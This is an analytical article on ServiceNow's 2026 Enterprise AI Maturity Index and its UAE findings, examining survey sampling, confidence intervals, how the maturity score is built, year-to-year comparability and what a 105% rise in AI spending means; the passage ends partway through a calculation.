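# ServiceNow's finding that UAE organisations doubled their AI spending

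## What ServiceNow reported about the UAE

In mid-August 2026 ServiceNow, an American company that sells workflow software, reported that organisations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had raised their spending on artificial intelligence (AI) by 105% in a year. It also said that weak governance and disconnected data were limiting what those organisations could do with AI. The figures come from its Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2026, a yearly survey of executives. ServiceNow uses their answers to compute an AI maturity score, which rates from 0 to 100 how well an organisation has equipped itself to use AI. UAE organisations averaged 48, up 13 points from 2025.

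TradeArabia published *UAE firms’ AI spending up, but execution gaps emerge* (2026) on 18 August. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, ran a long version of the same text, with two statements from ServiceNow's head for the Middle East and Africa.

### The company and the survey

A workflow is the series of steps that a piece of office work goes through. A new employee, for example, needs a laptop, a door pass and an entry on the payroll, so three departments have to act. ServiceNow's software sends each task to the right department and tracks whether anyone has done it. The company said in its September release for India, *India’s enterprise AI investment surges 119%* (2026), that its platform handles more than 100 billion workflows a year. Fortune (2026) put the company's value in May at roughly $95 billion and described a large expansion of its AI "specialists", programs that ServiceNow sells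 to complete work rather than just help with it. ServiceNow therefore has a commercial interest in the subject of its survey.

The research firm ThoughtLab conducted the survey for ServiceNow. According to Arabian Reseller's *UAE AI Investment Surges 105%* (2026), the firm questioned 4,500 executives and 2,000 employees in 19 countries, and the UAE findings are based on answers from 100 of those executives.

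ServiceNow published the global results on 9 June 2026, on the page that introduces the third edition of its index, *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2026* (2026). The worldwide average on the index fell from 44 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, then rose to 51 in 2026. The company then released national versions for Germany in mid-July, Australia at the end of July, Singapore on 17 August, the UAE at about the same time, and India on 8 September. The UAE announcement was therefore part of a worldwide study, which someone who read only that announcement could easily miss.

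### What the terms mean

Agentic AI takes actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. If an employee wants to claim back a taxi fare, a chatbot explains the procedure, while an agent reads the receipt, fills in the form and sends it to the finance department. The label also covers simpler uses. *Using AI* (Ramzipoor, 2026), an article on ServiceNow's own site, describes how most businesses use their agents today. A customer service worker gets a draft reply to approve, or a procurement analyst opens a purchase request and finds the fields already complete. In these cases the agent mostly saves typing, and the person still makes the decision.

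An autonomous workflow is a multi-step business process that AI carries out without a person checking every step. With the same purchase request, the software would look up whether the item is in the storeroom, check the department's remaining budget, choose an approved supplier, place the order and file the invoice. A buyer might see only the unusual cases.

It is a little unclear how much human checking the term allows. In *Inside ServiceNow's AIQ data, the widest gap between AI leaders and laggards*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported from a conference that Diana David, ServiceNow's director of futures, spoke of workflows "not checked by human beings at every step", which leaves room for a person at some steps. ServiceNow's *4 ways to improve AI execution*, an article about Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA), is stricter and has AI doing the whole job "without human hand-offs". A firm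 whose manager signs off the final payment would fit David's description but not the article's.

Siloed data is data in separate systems that people and software cannot easily find, match or use together. If the purchasing department keeps its records in one program and the storeroom keeps its stock list in another, an agent with access only to the purchasing records may order forty chairs that the storeroom already has. Ramzipoor similarly says that an agent inside purchasing, inventory or financial planning can do useful work there but cannot coordinate work across all three.

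A legacy system is older software that an organisation still depends on and that is hard to connect to newer tools. An example would be a payroll program from the 1990s that prints a monthly report but has no way for other programs to look up its data. Legacy systems and siloed data often go together, since data tends to stay locked in software that cannot exchange it. ServiceNow gives the example of a network failure, which a basic tool in a disconnected system logs as another ticket for the IT department, whereas AI with access to connected systems can work out which customers have lost service and arrange messages to them.

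AI governance means an organisation's rules, responsibilities and checks for its AI, including testing, auditing and risk assessment. For example, before a shop lets an agent approve refunds, it might test the agent on last year's claims, cap the amount it can pay out, name a manager who answers for its mistakes and have someone review a sample of its decisions each month. ServiceNow's *Australia's AI investment surges, yet governance is holding productivity back* (2026) describes a real case, though it involves ServiceNow's own product. The Salvation Army in Australia gave its staff an AI assistant, Goldie, that answers questions from approved internal systems and follows each employee's existing access rights. The charity's rules have three layers: its overall AI strategy, limits on responsible use, and controls specific to the tool.

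### The results

Middle East AI News reported the UAE results alongside those for Saudi Arabia, where ThoughtLab also surveyed 100 executives. Most of the worldwide figures are on ServiceNow's page for the global report. The share with autonomous workflows comes from *New research* (Struble, 2026), an article by a research manager at ServiceNow. The share with testing and auditing processes comes from ServiceNow's *Singapore agentic AI adoption doubled in 2026* (2026).

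| Measure | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI spending over one year | 105% | 124% | 110% |
| AI maturity score (out of 100) | 48 | 50 | 51 |
| Organisations that use agentic AI | 57% | 48% | 59% |
| Organisations that have built autonomous workflows with it | 7% | 10% | 9% |
| Organisations that have replaced legacy systems with an integrated platform | 14% | 13% | 16% |
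| Executives who name data accuracy, access and management as a major barrier | 77% | 67% | 71% |
| Organisations with AI testing, auditing and risk processes | 16% | 18% | 20% |

The wording behind a row sometimes differs between publications. For the UAE, ServiceNow counted organisations that "have implemented" agentic AI. Struble's worldwide 59% are organisations that have "moved beyond piloting" it, and the 9% are those that have made progress in building autonomous workflows, which sounds a bit easier than having built one. Both sets of figures probably come from the same survey questions, so the rows are comparable, though not precisely.

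The 105% rise in AI spending made the headlines, but it is the figure on which the UAE looks least unusual. It is slightly below the global average of 110% and further below the 113% that ServiceNow's *Die KI-Welle rollt* (2026), the German release, gives for EMEA as a whole. AI budgets roughly doubled in all six countries for which ServiceNow announced a figure, and the UAE had the smallest increase. The rise was 108% in Singapore, 115% in Australia, 118% in Germany, 119% in India and 124% in Saudi Arabia.

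GDN Online's text opens with a "major disconnect" between spending and execution in the UAE, which is the global report's finding with local numbers. The releases for other countries describe a similar gap. The German headline translates as "The AI wave is rolling, but the foundations are missing". The Australian release contrasts a spending boom with poor governance and fragmented systems, and the Indian one contrasts the 119% rise with the 22% of organisations that have processes for testing, auditing and assessing the risks of AI.

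The UAE's score rose 13 points to 48, which implies a 2025 score of 35, equal to the global average that year and one point above the EMEA average. Since then the global average has risen 16 points and the EMEA average 17, so both are now 51, three points above the UAE. This may be why the announcement refers to what UAE organisations must do to "regain their AI maturity edge".

Saudi Arabia seems to have overtaken the UAE. Middle East AI News gives the gains as 13% for the UAE and 17% for Saudi Arabia, but the percentage signs are almost certainly a mistake. A 13% gain would imply a UAE score of about 42 in 2025, which contradicts the 13-point gain in GDN Online's text. If the Saudi figure is also in points, Saudi Arabia climbed from 33 to 50. With only 100 executives surveyed in each country, its two-point lead could be chance.

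The UAE's executives sound most worried about data. 77% call it a major barrier, compared with 74% in India, 73% across EMEA and 72% in both Germany and Australia. 7% of UAE organisations have autonomous workflows, the lowest share in the six countries, though Australia is close at 8%. Noticeably fewer organisations use agents in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, but slightly more have built autonomous workflows with them, so widespread use of agents does not by itself lead to more ambitious deployment.

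### ServiceNow's explanation

UAE organisations expect AI to take almost a fifth of their total IT budgets by 2027, and ServiceNow does not see money as the problem. According to GDN Online, they are held back because many are adding AI on top of fragmented software, disconnected data and processes confined to single departments. They have made good progress on vision, strategy and leadership, but less on staff skills and on building AI into everyday processes. Struble found the same split worldwide, with organisations averaging 57 out of 100 for vision and leadership and only 40 for workflows that use AI.

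Saif Mashat, ServiceNow's vice-president for the Middle East and Africa, said the UAE government's long-term strategy and its lead in regulation had given organisations "a genuine head start", and that the challenge for businesses was now to show the same discipline. According to Mashat, the firms "pulling ahead" had moved on from pilots, or small trials, to orchestration, which means linking old systems, data, governance and AI agents so that work can pass between them under common supervision. Mashat also said that the leaders are now set apart by how well they put AI into operation rather than by how much they spend.

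Mashat wanted all of this to happen "in one control tower". ServiceNow sells a product called AI Control Tower, so the advice is also a sales pitch, though it may still be sound.

ServiceNow's headline message names two obstacles, data and governance, and the evidence for data is more direct. Among the executives, 77% called data a major barrier. On governance, the UAE figures give only the share of organisations that have testing, auditing and risk processes. ServiceNow infers that the other 84% are moving more slowly because they lack these processes. This is plausible, since a cautious manager might refuse to let an untested agent act alone. But a firm that has barely started with AI would also have little to test or audit, and in that case the missing processes would be a sign of slow progress, not its cause.

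The announcement also included figures on returns, among them an average return on investment of 160%, for the organisations with the highest maturity scores worldwide. ServiceNow calls this group Pacesetters, and it makes up about a fifth of the global sample. The announcement gave no return on investment for UAE organisations.

### The government's head start

Mashat's remark about a head start refers to a national effort that began more than a decade ago. According to The National's *UAE among 'most ambitious' AI markets, new report highlights*, the UAE wants its economy to depend less on oil and gas, and AI is one of the industries it has backed. It has a national AI strategy that runs to 2031 and, according to Computer Weekly, an AI ministry. It is also working with the United States on an AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The National lists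 Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies behind partnerships and investments in the country.

By some measures, the effort has paid off. In September 2026 Microsoft again ranked the UAE first among countries for AI adoption, and Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, reported that its lead over second-placed Singapore had grown. ServiceNow's index puts Singapore ahead, with a score of 53 to the UAE's 48. The two results need not conflict, because Microsoft ranked countries by how far they had adopted AI, while ServiceNow scored organisations on their strategy, data, staff, governance and processes. A country can have many keen AI users whose employers have changed very little about how work gets done. Middle East AI News similarly concluded from the survey that the government's push was ahead of what most businesses had managed to build.

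## How the survey and the maturity score work

Every UAE figure in the index is based on executives' answers to a questionnaire. ThoughtLab collected the answers, and ServiceNow used them to calculate percentages and a maturity score. The conclusions these results can support depend on who the executives were and how ServiceNow analysed their answers.

### Who answered

The 2026 survey covered 12 industries and, as Struble noted, included employees for the first time. The number of UAE executives fell from 148 in 2025 to 100. The survey also included 100 executives from Saudi Arabia, 200 from Singapore, and 350 each from Australia and India.

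Such round numbers suggest quotas, meaning the research firm decided in advance how many people it wanted from each country and recruited until it had them. The pattern is clearer in the 2025 edition, for which ServiceNow used a different firm, Oxford Economics. *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (Kotu, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) lists the respondents by industry. Seven industries had between 475 and 502 each, and the other four had between 275 and 278. Real economies are not divided this evenly. Australia also had more respondents than the United States that year, 560 compared with 522.

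Business surveys commonly use quotas, which ensure that small countries have enough respondents for a result of their own. But the "global average" then reflects the survey's chosen mix of countries and industries rather than the world's organisations. If ThoughtLab spread the 100 UAE executives evenly across 12 industries, there would be about eight per industry, which is too few to draw conclusions about UAE banks, for instance.

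The mix of industries and company sizes in a sample can also move a country's score. In 2025, 32% of technology organisations were Pacesetters, against 21% in heavy manufacturing, the next-highest industry. Size matters a little too. ServiceNow's *Smaller companies make bigger moves with AI* puts the 2025 average score at 33.4 for firms with fewer than 2,500 employees and 35.2 for larger ones. If a country's sample had a larger share of small firms than the year before, its score would fall by a fraction of a point even if no firm there had changed.

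ServiceNow has published little about how the research firms found these people. Kotu and colleagues wrote that the 2025 survey reached directors, senior directors and the C-suite (chief executives, finance chiefs and their peers) at 4,473 organisations, and that 48% of respondents were in the C-suite. For 2026, the study notes in ServiceNow's Singapore and Indian releases name ThoughtLab and give the sample sizes, but include no response rate or description of recruitment. Executives who agree to answer a long questionnaire about AI may well care more about AI than those who decline, which would push the scores up.

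### How precise the UAE figures are

If ThoughtLab had drawn its 100 executives at random from all organisations in the UAE, a second draw would have picked different people and produced slightly different percentages. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving the range of true values compatible with a sample result. If someone repeated the draw many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true share.

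The Wilson formula, a standard one for percentages, gives the two ends of the interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the 7% of UAE organisations with autonomous workflows, p is 0.07 and n is 100. The first bracket comes to 0.089 ± 0.054, and dividing by 1.038 gives a range from 3.4% to 13.7%. (The simpler textbook formula gives 2% to 12%, which sits too low for a share this small.) The same sum for the other UAE figures gives these ranges:

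| Measure | UAE result | 95% confidence interval | Global result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use agentic AI | 57% | 47–66% | 59% |
| Have built autonomous workflows | 7% | 3–14% | 9% |
| Have replaced legacy systems | 14% | 9–22% | 16% |
| Have testing, auditing and risk processes | 16% | 10–24% | 20% |
| Name data as a major barrier | 77% | 68–84% | 71% |

Every global figure lies inside the UAE's interval, so the survey does not show that UAE organisations differ from the rest of the world on any of these five measures.

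With 100 respondents and no reweighting, 7% is seven executives. If two more had reported autonomous workflows, the UAE would have matched the global figure. The gaps on agentic AI and legacy systems also amount to two executives each.

The UAE does slightly worse on all five results, which might hint at a small real difference. The evidence is weak because all five come from the same hundred people. If that group happened to include a few extra cautious or struggling firms, every figure would have been lower.

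Comparisons between two small samples are even less certain. The UAE leads Saudi Arabia on agentic AI by 57% to 48%, but the margin of error on that nine-point difference is about 14 points either way. The gap with Singapore on testing and auditing is more reliable. ServiceNow reported 28% for Singapore and 16% for the UAE, a 12-point difference with a margin of error of about 10 points.

The calculation for the maturity score also needs the standard deviation, which measures how widely organisations' scores spread around the average. ServiceNow's releases and its page for the index omit it, but Lichtenberg reported enough to work out a minimum. Pacesetters, roughly 21% of the sample, averaged 74, and everyone else averaged 45. These figures give an overall mean of 51.1, which agrees with the published 51. Pacesetters are therefore about 22.9 points above the mean and the others about 6.1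 below it. Squaring those distances, weighting them by group size and adding them gives a variance of about 140, so the standard deviation is at least about 11.8, the square root of that.

The true standard deviation must be larger than 11.8, because this calculation assumes that every Pacesetter scored exactly 74 and every other organisation exactly 45. If scores in the UAE are spread similarly, the margin of error for its 100 respondents is at least 1.96 × 11.8 ÷ √100, or 2.3 points. The UAE scored three points below the global figure, so even with this minimum margin, the gap is only just larger than chance would explain.

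The margin would widen to three points if the standard deviation were about 15.3, which would only require scores to vary by about 10 points within each of the two groups. This seems quite possible, since Pacesetters can score anywhere from 60 to 100 and the others anywhere below 60. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because scores of 48 and 51 could be 2.2 points apart (48.4 and 50.6) or 3.8 (47.6 and 51.4). The UAE may be a little below average, but the survey isn't precise enough to tell.

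The same method gives a margin of error of at least 3.3 points for the gap between Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which is only two points. Singapore's five-point lead over the UAE is more reliable, because its margin of error would stay below five points even with a standard deviation of 20.

All these margins cover only random sampling error. They assume a random sample, and ServiceNow has not said that it had one. If ThoughtLab's recruitment favoured large or enthusiastic organisations, the true figures could lie outside the intervals.

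### Executives rating their own organisations

The executives in the survey described their own organisations. ServiceNow and Oxford Economics asked them how strongly they agreed with a series of statements. *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2024* (2024) prints some of these, such as that the organisation had "a defined set of metrics in place" for measuring the return on AI. Neither edition's description of its method mentions an outside inspection. Some of the questions come close to asking respondents to rate their own work. In 2024, 81% of respondents said that the C-suite was actively engaged in AI, and in 2025 nearly half of respondents belonged to the C-suite.

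The new survey of employees is a partial check on the executives' answers. ServiceNow found that 53% of employees were unimpressed by how their leaders had handled the move to AI, while executives were largely confident in their AI strategy. Lichtenberg reported that 42% of employees said they were not getting enough training. In ServiceNow's Asia-Pacific results, 48% of employees complained of a lack of AI strategy from leadership. Yet based on executives' answers, organisations worldwide scored highest on vision and leadership.

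ServiceNow also asked both groups about AI's effects on employees, and employees were more likely than executives to name both good and bad ones. Among employees, 71% thought AI improved morale and job satisfaction, against 48% of executives, and 67% thought it made room for high-value work, against 46%. Loss of skills and dependence on AI were named by 34% of employees and 18% of executives, and moral and ethical concerns by 37% and 23%. Employees seem to expect more from AI, both good and bad, rather than simply being more pessimistic than executives, and their doubts are about how their own leaders are handling it.

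ServiceNow's UAE announcement had no employee results. If the 2,000 employees were spread evenly over the 19 countries, there would be about 105 per country, so a UAE figure would have had about the same margin of error as the executives' answers. The report had at least one finding about employees in the region. According to The National, it described Saudi employees as more resistant to AI than others and attributed this to rigid, risk-averse workplaces, siloed data and overlapping tools.

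A separate study suggests that organisations can greatly overrate their own AI maturity. *Ambition Is Everywhere, Maturity Is Rare* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, benchmarked 1,900 organisations in 20 markets. IDC sorted them into "survivors" and "thrivers" based on how respondents described their organisation's approach to AI, then scored them all by its own method. Only about one in six of the self-described thrivers reached the top two of IDC's five stages of maturity. IDC found that organisations could easily claim a board-backed strategy but often lacked enforceable controls, usable data and a prepared workforce.

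ServiceNow's score draws on many narrow questions, so it is harder for executives to inflate than a single question such as "Are you an AI leader?", but they can still flatter their organisations. Equal flattery everywhere would raise the scores without changing the ranking of countries, but executives in some countries may flatter more than those in others. Kotu and colleagues found in 2025 that organisations in India, the UAE and the UK were the most likely to "strongly agree" that they had the right mix of talent and skills, while those in France, Italy and Spain felt less prepared. The survey can't show whether organisations in the first three countries had better staff or their executives were just readier to choose the strongest answer.

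### From answers to a score

Kotu and colleagues explained how ServiceNow and Oxford Economics calculated the 2025 score, and the 2024 edition used the same method. They divided AI maturity into five pillars: strategy and leadership, workflow integration, talent and workforce, AI governance, and realising value from AI investment. They combined the answers to each pillar's questions into a single score, put the five scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged them.

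The researchers condensed the answers using principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping measurements with a few new ones, called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original answers. The weights are chosen so that the first component captures as much of the difference between respondents as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

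In a simple example, a hypothetical pillar asks executives to rate, from 1 to 5, how clear their organisation's AI vision is and how well the organisation measures AI's results. Organisations that do well on one question tend to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.6 (0 would mean no relation, and 1 a perfect one). The analyst first standardises both sets of answers, giving a and b, which each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much the answers differ.

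The first component is then (a + b)/√2, which is high for organisations that do well on both questions. Its variance is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The second is (a − b)/√2, which picks out organisations that do better on one question than on the other, and its variance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The total is 2, as it was for the two original questions, so the first component carries 1.6/2, or 80%, of the differences between organisations. An analyst who keeps only the first component has one number in place of two and has lost a fifth of the information. (Kotu and colleagues did not specify how many components they kept for each pillar. Keeping the first is the usual way to build an index.)

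The analyst then rescales the averages to run from 0 to 100, and the choice of endpoints can shift everyone's score. If 0 stands for the worst possible answers and 100 for the best possible, an organisation that answers 4 to both questions scores 75, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. If the analyst instead sets 0 and 100 at the lowest and highest averages in the sample, say 1.5 and 4.5, the same answers give a score of 83.

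Kotu and colleagues defined 0 as no AI maturity and 100 as full maturity, which sounds like the first approach. The top score of 57.9 that year points the same way, since a scale anchored to the best organisation in the sample would normally produce scores nearer 100. (It could still happen if different organisations led on different pillars.)

With only two questions, the method gives both the same weight. With three or more, a question gets more weight the more closely its answers correlate with answers to the others. The weight has little to do with how much the question matters to a business. For example, if nearly all organisations with a clear vision also trained their staff, but audits were about as common in badly run firms as in well-run ones, audits would count for less.

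Kotu and colleagues presented the method as "objective" and said that it gives "a fair and accurate picture of responses". It summarises the responses well but cannot show whether they are true. A high maturity score could even reflect an executive's tendency to give high ratings. If some executives rate everything highly and others rate everything modestly, their answers to different questions will rise and fall together, and the first component captures that kind of shared pattern.

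The last step is to average the five pillars with equal weight. This is a judgement, which Kotu and colleagues wrote reflected the researchers' view that all five were equally important. Because leadership made up a fifth of the overall score, some of the link between the two was automatic. This casts some doubt on the 2024 edition's claim that strong leadership was more "predictive" of a high overall score than any other factor.

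Spending probably also counted toward the maturity score. The 2024 edition reported that non-profit organisations did badly on the index's "spending and investment" dimension, and Kotu and colleagues still named a "spending" dimension in one of their calculations. If the 2026 index also included spending, organisations that doubled their AI budgets may have raised their maturity scores partly by doing so, and the findings on spending and maturity are not fully separate.

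ServiceNow's 2026 edition uses seven pillars: vision and leadership, management and culture, data modernisation, governance, talent and skills, AI-enabled workflows, and value creation. It also sorts organisations into four stages: Experimenter, Scaler, Advancer and Transformer. The edition's web page describes the stages but doesn't give the scores that divide them or explain how a score is calculated. The press releases mention only a "proprietary indexing model". ServiceNow used the same phrase in 2025, when the full report explained the calculation, so the phrase alone doesn't show that the method has changed.

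There is other evidence of a change, however. In *What Sets AI Pacesetters Apart?*, Brian Solis, ServiceNow's head of global innovation, wrote that he was working with the research team to "update the research methodology" for the results due in 2026. Solis helped create the index from an earlier framework with eight pillars.

### Whether the three years are comparable

The announcement that the UAE had gained 13 points assumes that a point in 2026 means the same as a point in 2025. The three editions compare as follows:

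| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research firm | Oxford Economics | Oxford Economics | ThoughtLab |
| Executives surveyed | 4,470 | 4,473 | 4,500 |
| Pillars | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| UAE score | 44 | 35 | 48 |
| Saudi Arabian score | 46 | 33 | 50 |
| Singaporean score | 45 | 34 | 53 |
| Global average | 44 | 35 | 51 |
| Pacesetters' average | 54 | 44 | 74 |

ServiceNow's *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (2025), a data sheet on Europe and the Middle East, gives the earlier scores as 35 for the UAE and 33 for Saudi Arabia. The UAE's score then rose to 48, a gain of 13 points or 37%, and Saudi Arabia's rose to 50, a gain of 17 points or 52%. Middle East AI News mistakenly reported these gains as 13% and 17%. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia and UAE AI Spending Rises as Enterprise Execution Lags*, which names Middle East AI News as its source, has the same mistake. The National and MEA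 Tech Watch's *UAE AI spending jumps 105% but execution gaps constrain enterprise maturity* both had the UAE figure right.

Even the correct percentages mean little, because they depend on where the scale happens to start. If it ran from 100 to 200, the same change in UAE organisations would have moved the score from 135 to 148, a rise of under 10%.

The more serious problem is the change of scale. The rise in the overall average from 35 to 51 cannot be due only to the two new pillars, management and culture and data modernisation, which have no clear counterpart among the old five. Organisations scored 40 on their worst pillar in 2026 and 57 on their best, so even the lowest score was above the previous year's average. If ServiceNow still weights the pillars equally, the seven scores add up to 7 × 51 = 357. The two new pillars can have contributed at most 2 × 57 = 114, which leaves an average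 of at least 48.6 for the five familiar ones. That average must have risen by about 14 points or more, through improvements in the organisations, different questions, different respondents or a different way of rescaling the answers.

Scores rose within each country, so a change in the mix of countries does not explain the higher average either. India had the largest share of Pacesetters in 2025, at 31%. Its part of the sample shrank from 11% to 8% in 2026, which should have lowered the average slightly.

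The rise in scores between 2025 and 2026 is hard to reconcile with a fixed scale. In 2025 fewer than 1% of the 4,473 organisations scored above 50, and the highest score was 57.9. In 2026 about 21%, or roughly 950 organisations, scored above 60. Organisations outside the top group averaged 45 that year, slightly more than the 44 that the top group, the Pacesetters, had averaged in 2025.

The gap between Pacesetters and other organisations also widened. In 2025 Pacesetters averaged 44 and the rest about 33, a gap of 11 points. In 2026 the gap was 29 points. Leaders could have improved much faster than others, or a new scoring method could have spaced organisations further apart. The meaning of "Pacesetter" has also changed. In 2024 it required a score of at least 50. Almost no organisation would have reached that score in 2025, yet ServiceNow counted 18.2% as Pacesetters that year. The label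 now seems to describe roughly the top fifth of each year's sample.

One of the survey's measures moved in the opposite direction to the maturity score. According to Struble, the share of organisations that had integrated AI across different business functions was 29% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, then fell to 16% in 2026. Organisations do not usually undo this kind of integration within a year, and it is hard to believe that almost half of them did. The fall is more likely to be due to a reworded question, a stricter set of possible answers or a different kind of respondent, any of which could also have changed the maturity score.

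The fall may be partly due to organisations moving from the "integrated" stage to a more advanced one. This assumes that respondents picked a single stage in 2026, as they seem to have done in 2024, when the three answers to the question about AI in work processes added up to 99%. But ServiceNow does not explain the fall that way. Struble took it as a sign that organisations were "succeeding at a version of AI that won't scale".

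ServiceNow attributes the rises and falls in the average score to business conditions rather than to measurement. In its web article *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (2025), the company blamed that year's fall on a shortage of AI skills, worries about data privacy and security, and a lack of coherent adoption plans. Wright and Solis, in *Is declining AI maturity a sign of progress?*, added that AI was moving faster than most companies could follow, and that after the hype executives were realising they were not sure what they wanted to do with it.

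This explanation is plausible, because if executives judge themselves against what AI can now do, their scores can fall even if their organisations haven't changed. The 2026 result is harder to explain this way. AI progress hardly slowed in the following year, so the average should have dropped again or at least stayed low, but it rose by 16 points.

ServiceNow gives a different reason for the rebound. Struble wrote that organisations were entering "an execution phase with clearer direction and more accountability", under a heading about how the definition of AI maturity has evolved. By ServiceNow's account, maturity meant adopting AI and running pilots in 2024, but in 2026 it means putting AI to work. It is reasonable for a company to update its definition, but if the definition changed, the scores of 44, 35 and 51 do not all measure the same thing.

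In its Singapore release, ServiceNow called the country's recovery "structural", citing the 23% of organisations there that had replaced legacy systems and the 28% that had processes for AI risk. It gave no 2025 figures for either, so readers cannot tell whether they had improved.

Some of the rise in the maturity score is surely real, because the use of agentic AI grew. In 2025 only a third of organisations had reached the pilot stage, while in 2026, 59% had moved beyond pilots. ServiceNow reported that in Singapore the share using agentic AI rose from 22% to 51%.

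Every country's score on the 2025 data sheet fell by between 9 and 13 points. In 2026 the UAE's score rose by 13 points, Australia's by 15, Saudi Arabia's by 17 and Singapore's by 19. A change in the scale would move all countries in the same direction, but so would a technology that reached them all at once. The 2025 fall is harder to explain, because the published method had stayed the same. The choice of respondents may have caused it. The 2024 survey covered only organisations that already used AI, whereas ServiceNow wrote on the 2025 data sheet that "most" organisations were using it, which suggests that the second sample included some that were not.

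IDC's benchmark is the best outside comparison, and it hardly moved. The average organisation's score rose from 2.39 to 2.43 on IDC's five-stage scale, and 61.3% of organisations were still in the two lowest stages, though the share in the highest stage grew from 0.4% to 3.1%. This cannot prove that ServiceNow's scale shifted, because IDC used a different sample and different questions, and also changed its method in 2026 by making governance a separate dimension. But two surveys of the same subject in the same year should not differ so widely on whether much had changed. ServiceNow could settle the matter by rescoring the 2025 answers with the 2026 method and publishing the result.

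Until then, the 13-point gain is poor evidence of how much UAE organisations have improved. Their position relative to others is a safer guide, because any change to the scale affected every country. The UAE matched the global average in 2024 and 2025, and was three points below it in 2026.

That slip looks even smaller given the wider spread of scores in 2026. The method that gave a minimum standard deviation of 11.8 for 2026 gives only 4.2 for 2025, so a three-point gap in 2026 is about as large, relative to the spread, as a one-point gap in 2025. The UAE led Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden by one point in 2025, a lead that would not have seemed important.

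The next edition may be no easier to compare with earlier ones. According to Lichtenberg, ServiceNow plans to add agentic AI to the measure in 2027 and look more closely at what companies deploy and whether they gain commercially from it. ServiceNow's Diana David would not rule out another dip in the score.

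## What a 105% rise in AI spending means

The 105% rise depends on what executives counted as AI spending, which two years they compared and how ThoughtLab combined their answers. ServiceNow does not explain any of this or quote the survey question on its page for the index or in its releases for Germany, Australia, Singapore and India, and Struble wrote only that spending had "doubled". The change from five pillars to seven cannot have distorted the figure, because it does not depend on the maturity scale.

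### What executives may have counted

A chatbot subscription is clearly AI spending. It is less clear whether to count a new database that an AI project needs, the salary of someone who spends half the week on that project, or an old program that gains an AI feature.

Suppose a company spent $1m on AI tools last year and another $1m on customer service software without AI. This year the supplier adds an AI assistant to the software and raises the price to $1.1m, and nothing else changes. If the company counts only the extra $100,000 as AI, its AI spending has risen by 10%. If it counts the whole $1.1m, its AI spending has risen by 110%, although its total bill has gone up by only 5%.

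This kind of relabelling is a real possibility in the UAE. In KPMG's UAE technology report (2026), partner Maher Kilani said organisations there were building AI into their core business platforms "rather than treating it as a standalone initiative". The more they do this, the harder it is to tell which part of a software bill is for AI.

Many executives also have no ready figure to look up. Creative Strategies' *The E/AI Index*, based on a panel of chief information officers, found that 69% of respondents had a dedicated AI budget. The rest would have to add up spending on licences, cloud computing, consultants and staff time. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50m and reported that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their function (finance, say, or human resources) had spent on AI in 2025. An executive who doesn't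 know that figure can only guess when a survey asks how much spending has grown.

### Which years they compared

ServiceNow comes closest to explaining the figure in its German release, which reports that AI spending is rising by an average of 118% "im laufenden Jahr" (in the current year) compared with the year before. That seems to mean 2026 compared with 2025. But Short (2026) had already quoted the global figure of 110% in *5 ways AI innovation leaders beat the competition* on 5 May. ThoughtLab must have collected its answers by then, when nobody could know what their organisation would spend in the whole of 2026. If the figure does compare those two years, much of the rise was a budget or a forecast.

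Compare the Cloud's headline, *UK AI spending rose 102% last year*, suggests a comparison of 2025 with 2024, which would mean that the organisations had already spent most of the money. Organisations do not always spend what they budget, but ServiceNow's Singapore release uses "budgets", "AI spend" and "investment" for what seems to be a single measure, so its wording does not show whether the figure is for money spent or money budgeted.

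### Average growth and total growth

There are two common ways to calculate growth for a group of organisations, and they can give very different results. Take a large firm that raises its AI spending from $10m to $11m and a small one that goes from $0.1m to $0.4m:

| | Last year | This year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | $10m | $11m | 10% |
| Small firm | $0.1m | $0.4m | 300% |
| Average of the two growth rates | | | 155% |
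| Both firms' spending added together | $10.1m | $11.4m | 13% |

Both results are correct. The 155% is the average firm's increase in spending, while the 13% is the increase in total spending. A supplier that wants to know how fast its market is growing needs the 13% figure, as does anyone who reads "UAE AI spending jumps 105%" as a statement about the whole country.

The average of growth rates is higher here because the small firm counts as much as the large one, and small budgets can multiply easily. A firm that spent $20,000 on a trial last year can increase its spending tenfold this year with far less difficulty than a firm that already spends $20m.

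The German phrase "im Durchschnitt" (on average) suggests that ServiceNow averaged the firms' growth rates. This would also have been easier to survey, since ThoughtLab could ask each executive for a percentage. To work out growth in total spending, it would have needed each respondent's spending for both years. But ServiceNow wrote on its global page that "spending more than doubled in a single year", which most people would take to mean the total.

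An average can also hide large differences between organisations. If 95 of the 100 UAE organisations had raised their AI spending by 50% and the other five by 1,150%, the average rise would be 105%. The median, the middle value when all the answers are in order, would be 50% and would better describe a typical organisation. ServiceNow's announcements do not include a median.

### Whether the global figures fit together

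ServiceNow published three other global figures that make it possible to test what kind of growth it measured. In the Singapore release, ServiceNow reported that AI takes 15.8% of IT budgets worldwide, that organisations expect to raise AI spending by 81% next year, and that they expect AI's share to reach about 20% by 2027. For a single organisation that pays for all its AI from the IT budget, these quantities are linked:

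new share = old share × (1 + growth in AI spending) ÷ (1 + growth in the IT budget)

If the IT budget stays flat, an 81% rise in AI spending takes AI's share of it from 15.8% to 28.6% (15.8 × 1.81). For the share to end up at 20%, the IT budget would have to grow by 43% in one year (28.6 ÷ 20 = 1.43).

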